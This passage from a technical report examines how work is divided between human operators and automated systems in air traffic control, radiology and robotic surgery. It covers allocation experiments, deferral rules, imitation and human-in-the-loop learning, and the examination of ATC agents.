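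So controllers were willing to delegate, but much of what they delegated was the part of a flight that needed no decisions. That may save less work than one would expect from the percentages, and the controllers' workload ratings showed no clear relation to the share of flights they had delegated. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) mentions a 1990s proposal to put problem-free flights in a separate group, which gave limited relief because controllers already gave those flights little attention. The paper concludes that the machine also needs to take some flights that require active control. This is a difficulty for Path B, because the safest flights to start with are those that save the least time.

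With six participants, each seeing only one scheme, the study can't show which scheme is best. The simulation also had no wind, no radio calls and no delay before pilots acted, and the machine followed simple written rules. The results show how controllers divide work with a reliable and fairly predictable system. A learned system could make errors that this machine never made, and controllers might then delegate less.

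### Keeping interacting flights together

The Delft researchers next looked for a better way to identify simple flights. Fifteen Maastricht controllers rated the complexity of 36 individual flights, each added to a still radar picture of real traffic. Their ratings depended mostly on how a flight might interact with others. The controllers differed on many flights but agreed well about the easiest and the hardest, so a centre could use one allocation scheme for all its controllers, at least for those flights.

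De Rooij then tested this idea with 14 controllers licensed for the Brussels sectors. Each worked the same 25 minutes of traffic twice, and the two halves of the group did the runs in different orders. The scenario used real flight plans from a Saturday in September 2023 and had 88 flights, with up to 35 under control at once. This time the division was fixed, so controllers couldn't take flights back.

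One run used a flow-based scheme, which sorted flights by traffic stream and by how far they had to climb or descend. The other used an interaction-based scheme, which simulated all the planned routes in advance and assigned any two flights that would come within 10 miles of each other to the same side. Each scheme aimed to give the machine about half the traffic.

| Result | Flow-based | Interaction-based |
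|---|---|---|
| Flights under the controller, first 20 minutes | 48% | 45% |
| Flights under the controller, last 5 minutes | 63% | 46% |
| Average level changes ordered by the controller, first 20 minutes | 33 | 41 |
| Controllers who got a short-term conflict alert | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Controllers who disliked the scheme a great deal | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

Nine of the 14 controllers preferred the interaction-based scheme, two preferred the flow-based one, and three had no preference. When interacting flights were grouped, controllers spent less effort checking whether the machine's flights would interfere with theirs. The total distance flown was almost the same under both schemes.

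The two schemes differed greatly in conflict alerts, but most of the alerts came from a single crossing, where the machine descended flights to Amsterdam later than a controller would have. Under an agreement between control units, these flights should reach flight level 250 ten miles before a point near the Dutch border, but the machine aimed to reach it at the point itself. The machine handled the Amsterdam arrivals in the flow-based run, while controllers handled them in the interaction-based run. A machine that followed the agreement might have caused few alerts under either scheme. The workload result has a similar problem, because controllers reported significantly lower workload with the interaction-based scheme only in the last five minutes, when they also had far fewer flights.

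The interaction-based scheme also benefited from a calculation made before the run, whereas a live system has to predict interactions as traffic arrives. Verkade (2026) attempted this in a TU Delft master's thesis, *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control environment*. The allocator counts the predicted interactions along each flight's path and considers how many would involve one human-controlled and one machine-controlled flight. It also keeps a minimum number of flights under human control and a minimum number under machine control.

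In offline simulations with real traffic, the allocator consistently gave the more complex flights to the human and kept the workload balanced. Two professional controllers who then tried it reassigned many flights by hand and had little trust in the allocator or the automation. Two people are too few for a firm conclusion, but their reaction suggests that an allocator shouldn't be judged only on how well it handles complexity. A controller may want to keep a simple flight, for example because it is part of a plan for the next ten minutes that the allocator has no data on.

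### When a controller's flight meets the machine's

No allocation of flights prevents every conflict between a human-controlled flight and a machine-controlled one. The Delft researchers call these mixed conflicts. One can arise when a pilot asks for a different flight level or a storm pushes two separate streams of traffic together. De Rooij and colleagues list three ways to resolve such a conflict in their 2022 paper.

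- The controller solves it, or hands the second flight to the machine so that the machine has both.
- The machine proposes a solution, which goes ahead under consent or veto. If the solution moves the controller's own flight, the paper recommends consent.
- The machine steers its own flight around the controller's flight.

Having the controller solve mixed conflicts protects the controller's plan, which the machine has no information about. Both experiments used this arrangement, and controllers in both had problems with it. In the six-controller experiment, all six reported paying less attention to the blue flights, though they were still responsible for them. One got an unexpected conflict alert and said he had missed the automated aircraft because it emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft". In the 14-controller experiment, some complained that they had to turn their own flight when the easiest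 solution was for the machine to start a planned descent earlier.

Letting the machine move its own flight would solve that problem, but the controller and the machine may then react to the same conflict at once. Both may turn or climb their flights, and then both may correct again. De Rooij suggests letting the machine resolve a mixed conflict when there is an obvious solution, such as when its flight still has to descend and the controller's is already at the right level. In other cases, the controller could ask it to act. That seems sensible, provided the screen shows who is dealing with the conflict.

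Mixed conflicts also raise the question of who is responsible for the machine's flights, which affects the whole case for Path B. In the Delft concept, the controller is ultimately responsible for every flight in the sector, including the machine's. The controller must therefore either monitor the machine's flights or be responsible for aircraft nobody is watching. Path B avoids this monitoring only if someone else takes responsibility for those flights. Maastricht has commissioned legal work on this, and Hendrickx summarises the expected change as a shift of liability from operators to organisations and producers.

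### DIRC and the simulations at 125% of capacity

DLR has followed a similar idea in LOKI, a four-year project on cooperation between people and AI in aviation. The project's digital controller, DIRC, takes on work within its capabilities while a human handles the rest of the same sector. The two can change who does what as traffic develops, so the division of work is more flexible than in the 14-controller experiment.

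DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector. DLR's *Smarter Skies*, an announcement for a trade event, gives the same figure as 125% of declared capacity and says the traffic was handled "safely and efficiently" in exercises with European controllers. The announcement presents DIRC as a way for one controller to run a sector alone.

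This would be a large gain. If declared capacity assumes the usual two controllers, one person with DIRC would handle two and a half times the declared capacity per controller. But the figure supports little more than further testing, because neither announcement gives the number of participants, the length of the runs, the share of flights DIRC took or the measure of safety. The announcements also don't report how the same controllers would manage at 125% without DIRC. Declared capacity is a planning limit that includes some margin, so skilled controllers in a simulator might exceed it for a while unaided.

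Extra capacity also makes failures harder to handle. Suppose a sector can accept 40 flights an hour without DIRC, and 50 when DIRC takes 20 of them. The human has the other 30, which is comfortable. If DIRC stops, the human suddenly has all 50, which is 10 over the limit. A centre that kept to 40 and used DIRC only to reduce workload would avoid this overload but gain no capacity. The system's scope is therefore limited both by the number of flights it can control well and by the number that people can take back.

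### A rule for deferring individual cases

In a hospital or a plant, the system often makes the division one case at a time, by deferring some cases to the operator. A general rule for deferral compares expected costs. The system should take a case when

*p*<sub>s</sub> × *L*<sub>s</sub> < *p*<sub>o</sub> × *L*<sub>o</sub> + *t*

Here *p*<sub>s</sub> is the probability that the system errs on this case, and *L*<sub>s</sub> is the loss from that error. The symbols *p*<sub>o</sub> and *L*<sub>o</sub> mean the same for the operator, and *t* is the cost of the operator's time.

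Suppose a hospital uses software to look for fractures in wrist X-rays. An error by the software or a radiologist costs €2,000 on average, in further treatment and harm to the patient. A radiologist makes an error on 2% of these images and spends €10 worth of time on each. The expected cost of sending an image to the radiologist is 0.02 × €2,000 + €10, or €50. The software should take an image if its expected cost is below €50, which means its probability of error is below 2.5%.

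If the software has a 1% chance of error on an image, the expected cost is €20, so the software takes it. At 6% the expected cost is €120, and the software defers to the radiologist. At 2.3% the software takes the image even though the radiologist would be slightly more accurate, because under the rule the time saved is worth more than the lost accuracy. A hospital that finds this unacceptable can set the cost of time to zero, but it will then need more radiologists.

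The rule also depends on how well the operator handles that kind of case. If a plaster cast hides part of the bone and radiologists make errors on 10% of such images, the expected cost of deferral becomes €210. The software should then keep the image even if its own chance of error is 6%, because deferring an uncertain case only helps if the radiologist is likely to do better.

All of this depends on the software estimating its own errors accurately. Suppose it is overconfident and reports a 1% error probability for 1,000 images when the true figure is 5%. It takes them all, with nobody else checking, and makes 50 errors, while radiologists would have made 20. The hospital saves €10,000 in time but loses €60,000 through the extra errors.

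An error estimate that is right on average can also lead the system to take images it should defer. Suppose the software reports a 2% chance of error for each of 1,000 images and makes 20 errors. If 11 of those errors are in 100 images from a new portable scanner, the true rate is 11% for those images and 1% for the other 900. The rule should defer the portable-scanner images, because their expected cost is €220 each, but it doesn't because the reported 2% is below the threshold. A fixed limit on scope, such as excluding the new scanner until someone has tested it, works better here than relying on the software's own confidence.

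Confidence estimates would have to be even more accurate in air traffic control. If an accident costs €100 million and the controller's time on a flight costs €10, a difference in error probability of one in ten million offsets the time saved. No confidence estimate can plausibly be that accurate. Flights also aren't independent as X-rays are, since moving one flight to the machine changes the work on those around it. These are good reasons to start with a category that people can test as a group, such as overflights at night, and to use confidence estimates only to pass more flights within it to the controller.

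The operator's error rate in the formula can also change. A controller who receives a conflict shortly before the deadline for a decision is more likely to make an error than one who has followed it from the start. The system therefore has to defer early enough for the operator to understand the case, and the formula should use the operators' error rate after a handover.

### Learning to defer

Developers can set the deferral threshold by hand or train a system to find it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced the term "learning to defer" for methods that train a model to take the human decision-maker's strengths into account. The training data must include the correct answer and the operator's decision for each case. From these, the method can learn where the system tends to be right and the operator wrong, and the reverse. A system that is mediocre overall can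 still be useful if it is good at the cases operators find difficult.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) applied this to medical images in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. Their method, CoDoC, learns from past cases when to accept an existing diagnostic system's result, based on its confidence score, and when to pass the case to a clinician. It doesn't need the images. On data from British breast screening, they compared it with the usual process, in which two people read each case and a third gives an opinion if they disagree. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives with the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

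The CoDoC comparison used past records of decisions that clinicians had made under the old procedure, whereas MASAI changed how radiologists worked and followed the women afterwards. The clinicians in the CoDoC records had read easy and difficult scans together. In a clinic that used CoDoC, they would read mostly the deferred scans, knowing that the software's result was uncertain, and might become more careful, more tired or more inclined to recall patients. If so, their error rate would differ from the one CoDoC had learned. A hospital would need to measure it again with the new mix of cases and adjust the deferral rule to match.

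## How a system learns a task from operators

A deferral rule is useful only if the system can handle the cases it keeps. Written procedures never cover the whole job, so developers use the operators' work as examples. They can record operators doing the job, or have operators correct the system while it practises.

### Copying recorded actions

Researchers call learning from such examples imitation learning. Its simplest form is plain copying:

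1. Operators do the task as usual while a recorder stores each situation and the action they took in it.
2. An algorithm adjusts a model until its actions match the operators' as closely as possible. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for any situation.
3. The policy does the task by itself. It acts, the situation changes, and it acts again.

In the third step, errors can compound because the policy's own actions now determine which situations arise. Recordings of a careful controller nearly always show aircraft far apart. If a policy trained on them turns an aircraft slightly late, two aircraft end up closer together than in almost any recording. The policy's training included few examples like this, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

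Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let ε be the policy's chance of error per step in situations that an operator would meet, *T* the number of steps, and *J* the expected cost of a whole run, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

*J*(policy) ≤ *J*(operator) + ε*T*²

One factor of *T* arises because the policy can make its first error at any of *T* steps, and the other because that error may lead to errors at every later step.

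With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step and a task of *T* = 100 steps, the limit is 10 extra mistakes per run. If errors stayed isolated, the average would be 0.1. About 9.5% of runs contain at least one error. In the realistic worst case, the policy never recovers from its first error and averages 4.9 mistakes per run, about half the limit. The gap widens with longer tasks. At 200 steps, the limit is 40, while isolated errors would average 0.2.

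Ross and colleagues had a person play a racing game and trained a simple model to copy the person's steering from the game's images. The track floats in space, and the kart can fall off. Training on more laps of good driving didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all similar and none showed how to get back from the edge.

### Labelling the system's own mistakes

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects examples from the situations the policy itself gets into.

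1. Train a first policy on recordings of the operator.
2. Let the policy do the task, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Have the operator label each of those situations with the correct action.
4. Add the labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled situations. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on a Super Mario game, with a planning program as the expert. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy that only copied it got stuck when it was right against one. DAgger's policy got stuck in the same places at first, but the program then labelled those situations and the policy learned to get out of them.

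Under DAgger's assumptions, the limit grows with *T* instead of *T*²:

*J*(policy) ≤ *J*(operator) + *u*ε*T* + a constant

*u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the operator takes over immediately afterwards. With *u* = 1 and the same ε and *T*, the main term is 0.1, a hundredth of the limit for plain copying. This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because the constant may be larger than 0.1 and ε now refers to the messier situations that policies reach during training, where an error rate of 0.001 is harder to achieve. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, though the kart needed far fewer than 100.

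For safety-critical work, the most important assumption is that *u* is small. A robot that misses its grip can try again, so the mistake sets it back a few steps. If it cuts the wrong vessel, or if two aircraft pass the last moment for a decision, even an excellent operator can't undo the mistake. Then *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit goes back to 10. DAgger therefore helps most with mistakes that someone can still correct.

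DAgger is also demanding for the operator. The kart's policy updated its steering five times a second, and the driver had to supply the correct steering for situations that the policy's driving had produced. An air traffic controller would have to choose a clearance for each moment of a traffic situation without seeing the result. Early policies also perform badly, so they have to practise in a simulator or another setting where mistakes are harmless. In early rounds, the expert can take control for part of the time, which keeps the policy out of some of the worst situations.

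### When the operator decides to take over

Operators usually find it more natural to take the controls than to label situations. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HG-DAgger, a 2018 variant of DAgger in which a person takes over when the policy is performing badly. The policy learns from what the operator did during the takeover. The operator sees the effect of each correction and can stop a dangerous run, but has to watch continuously and judge when to step in. DAgger's guarantee doesn't automatically apply here, because the guarantee depends on labels for the situations the policy reaches, including those in which the operator did nothing.

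A policy trained on late takeovers may learn to wait too long. Suppose the controller in the earlier head-on example, who needs a minute and a half to get one aircraft clear, takes over when the two are 30 miles apart. They will be 5 miles apart in 94 seconds, so the climb works with four seconds to spare. The recording now contains a successful climb at 30 miles, but not the small change ten minutes earlier that would have been much better. One way to limit the problem is to have the controller review the minutes before each takeover and mark when they should have acted. This amounts to DAgger's labelling for a few minutes instead of a whole shift.

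### Practice with a reward

A policy that only copies operators cannot learn that a different action would have worked better. Reinforcement learning lets a system try actions and learn from the results, but random trial and error can take too long on a real machine. Luo and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with human corrections in a robot system called HIL-SERL.

An operator first steers the robot to collect about 200 images of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. These images are used to train a classifier that gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The operator then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. After that, the robot practises, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to run into a problem.

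The system keeps a running estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of how much reward will follow action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it moves the estimate towards

*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ and *a*′ are the next situation and action, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.98, an action that leads to success ten steps later is worth 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.82. Credit for success thus spreads back to the earlier actions that made it possible. The algorithm stores corrections with both the demonstrations and the practice data and draws equally from the two stores, so human actions get extra weight. But it still judges them by their results, and the robot can end up with a better method than its teacher's.

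Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation learning from the same amount of human data. These are some of the tasks:

| Task | Robot training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
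| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

Across all the separately trained tasks, imitation averaged a 49.7% success rate and 9.6 seconds per attempt, while HIL-SERL averaged 100% and 5.4 seconds. The paper's summary gives training times of 1 to 2.5 hours, a range that excludes the timing belt task. The gain is too large to be chance, but both methods had the same human data and only HIL-SERL also had hours of practice, so the result shows what corrected practice adds on a workbench, where a failed attempt does little harm and a low-level controller keeps random movements safe. An air traffic centre can't let a system experiment with real aircraft, so the system would need to practise in a sufficiently realistic simulator.

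How operators correct the robot also matters. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when people made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because bad attempts then end in success and the system overestimates how promising the situations it had reached on its own were.

Later work tries to get more from each correction. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares its method with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five other robot tasks, measuring human intervention as well as success. Measuring intervention is useful for a workplace, where operators' time may cost more than the robot's. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticizes methods of this kind for applying reinforcement learning to a whole task instead of separating its stages.

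### A surgical robot that follows spoken corrections

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did separate the stages, for part of a gallbladder removal. Before removing the gallbladder, a surgeon has to clip and cut the duct and the artery leading to it. *SRT-H* divides this work into 17 tasks. The robot grasps the gallbladder, places three clips on one tube and cuts it, then does the same with the other, returning to a start position after each clip or cut.

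In SRT-H, a learned planner uses camera images to choose an instruction in words, and a second learned model turns that instruction into movements. According to the *SRT-H* project page (2025), the planner outputs a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the right gripper away from me", and a flag that determines which of the two the robot follows. If the clip applier misses its target, the planner can set the flag so that the robot adjusts before continuing.

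*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which contain over 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, or about 20 hours of recordings. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, operated the robot by remote control. They used clips that didn't lock and stopped short of closing the scissors, so they could repeat a task many times on the same tissue. They also deliberately put the instruments in wrong positions and recorded how to recover. These recovery recordings directly address the weakness of plain copying, but only for mistakes the researchers thought to stage.

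People can also correct the robot by voice. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot learns from such feedback, and gives "move the left arm a bit to the left" as an example. The project page calls this fine-tuning of the planner a high-level form of DAgger. Giving spoken corrections takes the operator much less effort than labelling movements, since the surgeon only has to say what should happen next.

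The team tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that it hadn't trained on. It completed all 17 tasks on each without human correction. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that people still loaded the clips and changed the tools, and that the robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon. It also reports that the planner's flag was right 95% of the time and its corrective instruction 70% of the time. The robot can succeed despite bad corrections because the planner looks again every three seconds. If errors in its corrective instructions were independent, it would make three in a row only 2.7% of the time. They probably aren't, because the planner may misread the same view again.

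Eight successes are a small sample. A system that failed on 30% of gallbladders would still complete eight in a row about 6% of the time. More importantly, the organs were outside the body, with no breathing or bleeding, and the team used only red dye to imitate blood. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* notes that the robot's wrist cameras were too bulky for the small openings of keyhole surgery. The result is good evidence that a robot can learn a long sequence and recover from ordinary slips, but little evidence of how it would handle emergencies in a living patient. Most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*.

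### What the recordings leave out

All these methods depend on operators' actions being worth learning from, but good operators disagree. If one controller turns an aircraft 20 degrees left to avoid another, and a colleague turns it 20 degrees right, both may be correct. A model fitted by least squares, the method in the kart experiment, predicts the average, which is to fly straight ahead into the conflict. Developers can use a model that keeps the two options apart, or they can standardise the examples. The gallbladder team standardised its examples by training its two assistants in the same technique and marking the instruments' start positions in their view. A system trained this way learns only one style, so operators who work differently may find its actions harder to follow.

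Recordings also include actions whose reasons were not recorded. A controller may hold an aircraft low because a pilot ahead has reported turbulence by radio. If the training data include only radar tracks and clearances, the model will associate the action with something else in the data, perhaps the airline or the time of day, and repeat it on a calm day. The Mario experiment has a similar limit. The planning program had access to the game's internal state, but the policy trained to copy it received only image features, so more demonstrations could not teach it decisions that depended on the missing information.

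Tech Briefs describes a project at the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California in which a researcher observes about 20 operators and asks why they do what they do. Asking helps only up to a point, because experienced operators have difficulty putting into words what they have learned over years. Another approach is to record operators' attention as well as their actions. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* models where surgeons direct their attention and uses this to control the camera during operations on living subjects. Surgeons reported less workload than with a human camera assistant. Where surgeons look is a clue to why they act, but two surgeons can look at the same vessel and worry about different things.

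Rare emergencies are the hardest gap to fill. If a certain failure affects one flight in 100,000, a log of 50,000 flights has about a 60% chance of containing no example. Developers sometimes widen the gap by leaving out unusual cases. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the pig tissues because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. That was sensible for a first dataset, but a surgeon's judgement matters most in those cases. A hospital using a system trained on this data would have to exclude patients with such anatomy, and have a surgeon check for it before the system starts.

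Control centres and hospitals could record operators in simulated emergencies, which many already use for training. These recordings would give the system more examples of known emergencies to learn from, but operators may behave differently when they know nobody is in danger. The only protection in an emergency that nobody has imagined is a system that defers early to an operator who can still do the work.

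### Teaching a system a missing procedure

Some missing knowledge is easier to write down than to demonstrate. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, describe a language-model assistant for engineers who keep an online data service running. These engineers respond to alarms and follow written procedures, called runbooks, though their work isn't safety-critical. When a ticket arrived, the assistant searched the runbooks and suggested what to do. In the second half of the study, it also compared its suggestion with what had solved the problem and proposed changes to the runbook, which an engineer had to review.

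One incident was caused by a faulty internal library that no runbook covered. The assistant found a loosely related page on dependency problems, which didn't help much. The engineer on call solved the problem by intuition, then wrote a new runbook for the assistant and the other engineers to use next time. The assistant couldn't have written that runbook because it had nothing to base one on. In another case, the assistant proposed checking a log file that didn't exist in that context, and a reviewer rejected the suggestion.

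The study covered 232 tickets over 17 weeks, with eight engineers. The runbooks grew from about 61,000 to 82,000 words, but D'Antonio and Xie couldn't show that they had become more specific or better organised. The engineers liked the assistant, and D'Antonio and Xie credit it with faster resolution. The weekly times don't support that very well, because they vary widely and some of the slowest weeks came near the end. The study also had no comparison group. It is more convincing as an example of how to add knowledge. Anyone can find and correct a mistake in the new page, as with any written rule. This method works only for knowledge that can be put into words, and engineers wrote less of it in some of the busiest weeks.

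### Learning between releases or during operation

DAgger and HIL-SERL update a policy repeatedly while it practises, but developers can stop training and freeze the policy before anyone relies on it. For a workplace, the important distinction is whether the system keeps changing once people rely on it.

With offline learning, developers collect recordings and corrections, train a new version between releases, and test it before putting it into use. Until then, the current version stays the same. With online learning, the system adjusts itself during live work, so a correction at nine o'clock can change what it does at ten. This is attractive when conditions change quickly. For example, if an airline's aircraft start descending more steeply, an online system could adapt within hours.

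Online learning has serious drawbacks in a control room. Each adjustment makes earlier test results a less reliable guide to the current system, and can also damage its existing skills. Operators who have learned where the system is weak may find that its weaknesses have changed since their last shift. The system also learns from careless corrections and late takeovers before anyone reviews them.

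A centre can avoid most of this by collecting corrections during operation but training the system on them offline. Experienced controllers can then discard bad examples and settle disagreements before training starts. Until the next release, however, the system will repeat mistakes that operators have already corrected, so the centre has to warn every watch about them or take the affected flights out of the system's scope.

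## Testing a task before it affects operations

A frozen version doesn't change during testing, so the results still apply to it when they come in. Testers can examine it in a simulator, or run it on live data without letting its outputs affect operations. Either way, they then have to decide how many successes are enough.

### An examination written for trainees

Air traffic services already have ways to decide whether a newcomer can control aircraft. Trainees at NATS, the British service, take a five-month basic course. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted that course for machines and called it Machine Basic Training.

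Human students attend classes and complete about 30 simulator exercises, giving instructions by voice to a colleague who plays the pilots. The exercises take place in Medway, an invented sector with challenges modelled on real en-route airspace. Instructors grade six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. The course covers only the fundamentals, and students who pass still need extensive advanced training before they can get a licence.

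British regulations set the course's objectives, and instructors assess 39 of them through practical exercises. Over 15 workshops, working controllers and instructors turned these objectives into detailed criteria for an AI agent. The list of what an agent must do also has 39 entries: 19 on controlling, 10 on planning, 7 on safety, 2 on coordination and 1 on communication. One safety entry requires suitable solutions when one aircraft is catching up with another.

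Carvell and colleagues left out radio phraseology, because agents send their instructions through software, and also human factors such as resilience after a mistake. Each exercise sets in advance the level at which an aircraft must leave the sector, so an agent never has to negotiate with a neighbouring controller and could pass without being able to do so.

The examination itself has four steps:

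1. Developers run their agent on the practice exercises as often as they like, and instructors can comment on what it does.
2. The agent controls three exercises of 30 minutes each, which the organisers have kept hidden.
3. An instructor watches each run, grades safety, controlling, planning and coordination from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes down the reasons.
4. A certified assessor reads the reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent has to be satisfactory in all four.

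There is no fixed pass mark. An assessor can forgive a small, isolated error but not a pattern of errors. Human students normally get close to full marks.

The exercises work as intended only if the simulated aircraft fly as they do in the college's simulator, because a slightly slower climb can create a conflict or remove one. Carvell and colleagues therefore repeated 46 recorded student runs of the three hidden exercises in their own simulator, with the same instructions at the same times. The average horizontal error was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less. In the least accurate exercise, about 8% of the aircraft were off by more than 2.5 miles or 500 feet, which is half the separation minimum. The team checked those aircraft by hand to make sure no conflict had appeared or disappeared.

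The grades depend on people's judgement, so the team also tested whether instructors agree. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some performed by students and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means two instructors put the runs in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. A second statistic, Kendall's W, was 0.64, but with seven raters this is nearly the same calculation in another form.

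Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong. It is clearly better than chance and was no weaker for agents than for students. But with a correlation of 0.59, two instructors can still easily grade the same run differently, which is a good reason to have an assessor read all the reports before anyone passes or fails.

### Why two agents that kept aircraft apart still failed

Project Bluebird, the research partnership that NATS belongs to, entered two agents. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and instructors. Falcon plans a path for every aircraft and keeps adjusting the paths until they meet the requirements as efficiently as possible. Neither agent performs a learned task, because people wrote Hawk's rules and Falcon's goals.

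| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon did well on coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit level. Hawk had no such guarantee, and in January three of its aircraft missed their exit levels, one by enough to affect two other sectors. The developers then changed Hawk's rules so that it found conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner. In August all its aircraft left at the right level.

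Falcon's low mark for controlling is more debatable. Falcon looks for highly efficient paths, which often differ from the orderly, repeatable techniques the college teaches. An unfamiliar solution isn't necessarily bad, but a controller who has to take over Falcon's traffic at short notice needs to recognise what it was doing, so there is a practical case for rewarding familiar techniques.

The safety marks are harder to dispute, although no aircraft lost separation in any of the runs. The college teaches students to *ensure* separation, which means that the instructions already given must keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no more. For example, an aircraft at flight level 300 may need to climb to 360 while another is about to cross its path at 340. The agent predicts that the first aircraft will be through 340 with eight miles to spare, and clears it straight to 360.

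The prediction may well be right, but if the pilot responds late or the aircraft climbs slowly, the two aircraft could come too close at 340 unless someone gives another instruction. A well-taught student would clear the climbing aircraft to 330, wait until the two had passed, and then clear it to 360. If the radio failed in the meantime, they would still be 1,000 feet apart.

The assessor's summary for Hawk lists six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction, which is more than one problem for every 15 minutes of traffic. Falcon also had several failures to ensure separation. Neither agent actually lost separation between aircraft, so the human examiners found problems that the simplest automatic measure, a count of separation losses, would have missed.

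Developers are trying to turn the principle into a calculation. Mallard, the agent described in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, simulates what would happen over 15 minutes if nobody gave further instructions, varying how the aircraft perform. Carvell and colleagues also plan to develop numerical measures and check them against instructors' judgements.

Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade after the second round. That is true of the number of competencies it met, but it still lacked the most important one. Carvell and colleagues mention only three examination exercises, so Hawk probably faced the same three in August, after its developers had read detailed reports on its January mistakes. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to those exercises.

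### Failing for lack of processing power

In the first round, one agent planned too slowly to be examined in real time, according to Richard Cannon of NATS in *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade association for air traffic services. The team limited how far ahead the agent could plan. It then responded quickly but sometimes struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, and it failed. Cannon, who doesn't identify the agent, says that the design was solid and that "the real issue was processing power". He calls the test a live trial, but it used traffic from the trainee exercises and involved no real aircraft.

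Cannon may be right about the design, but the assessor's comments that Carvell and colleagues quote are about technique, and Hawk's later progress came from changes to its logic. In any case, an agent fails if its plan arrives too late to be used, however good the plan is. Testers should run a system at the speed of the real process, on the hardware it will use. Results from a faster research computer may not carry over.

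### What a pass would mean for a learned agent

Any agent that can send instructions to the simulator, including a learned one, can take the same examination, because the result depends only on those instructions. Pepper and colleagues report that Bluebird's researchers have also built agents that use reinforcement learning, but the two rounds in 2025 covered only the rules-based and optimisation-based agents.

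Hidden exercises matter more for a learned agent. If it has practised thousands of times on the same 30 exercises, good scores on them may show only that it has learned those 30. It should also face new exercises at each attempt, because otherwise its developers can train it, even unintentionally, on the situations in which it failed.

A pass would also be weaker evidence of competence for an agent than for a student. A student who can resolve a crossing conflict in Medway can usually resolve one in a sector of a different shape, and the college knows from long experience roughly how well marks predict a student's later performance. Nobody has that experience with learned agents, and an agent might handle every conflict in Medway but fail when the routes cross at another angle. A fail is still informative, because an agent that can't ensure separation in 90 minutes of training exercises isn't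 ready for real traffic.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the system receives the same live data as the operators and works out what it would do, but its outputs never reach the process. Operators shouldn't see the outputs either, because they might change their decisions in response, and testers could no longer tell what the operators would have done without the system.

For every case, the log needs to contain:

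- the data the system had at that moment, and which version was running;
- what it proposed, or that it deferred, and when;
- what the operator did, and when;
- how the case ended.

The times are essential because a system that proposes a climb ten seconds after the controller has ordered one may just be reacting to the order in its data. The original data also matter, because databases often get corrected later. A test that uses the corrected version would give the system better information than it would have in operation.

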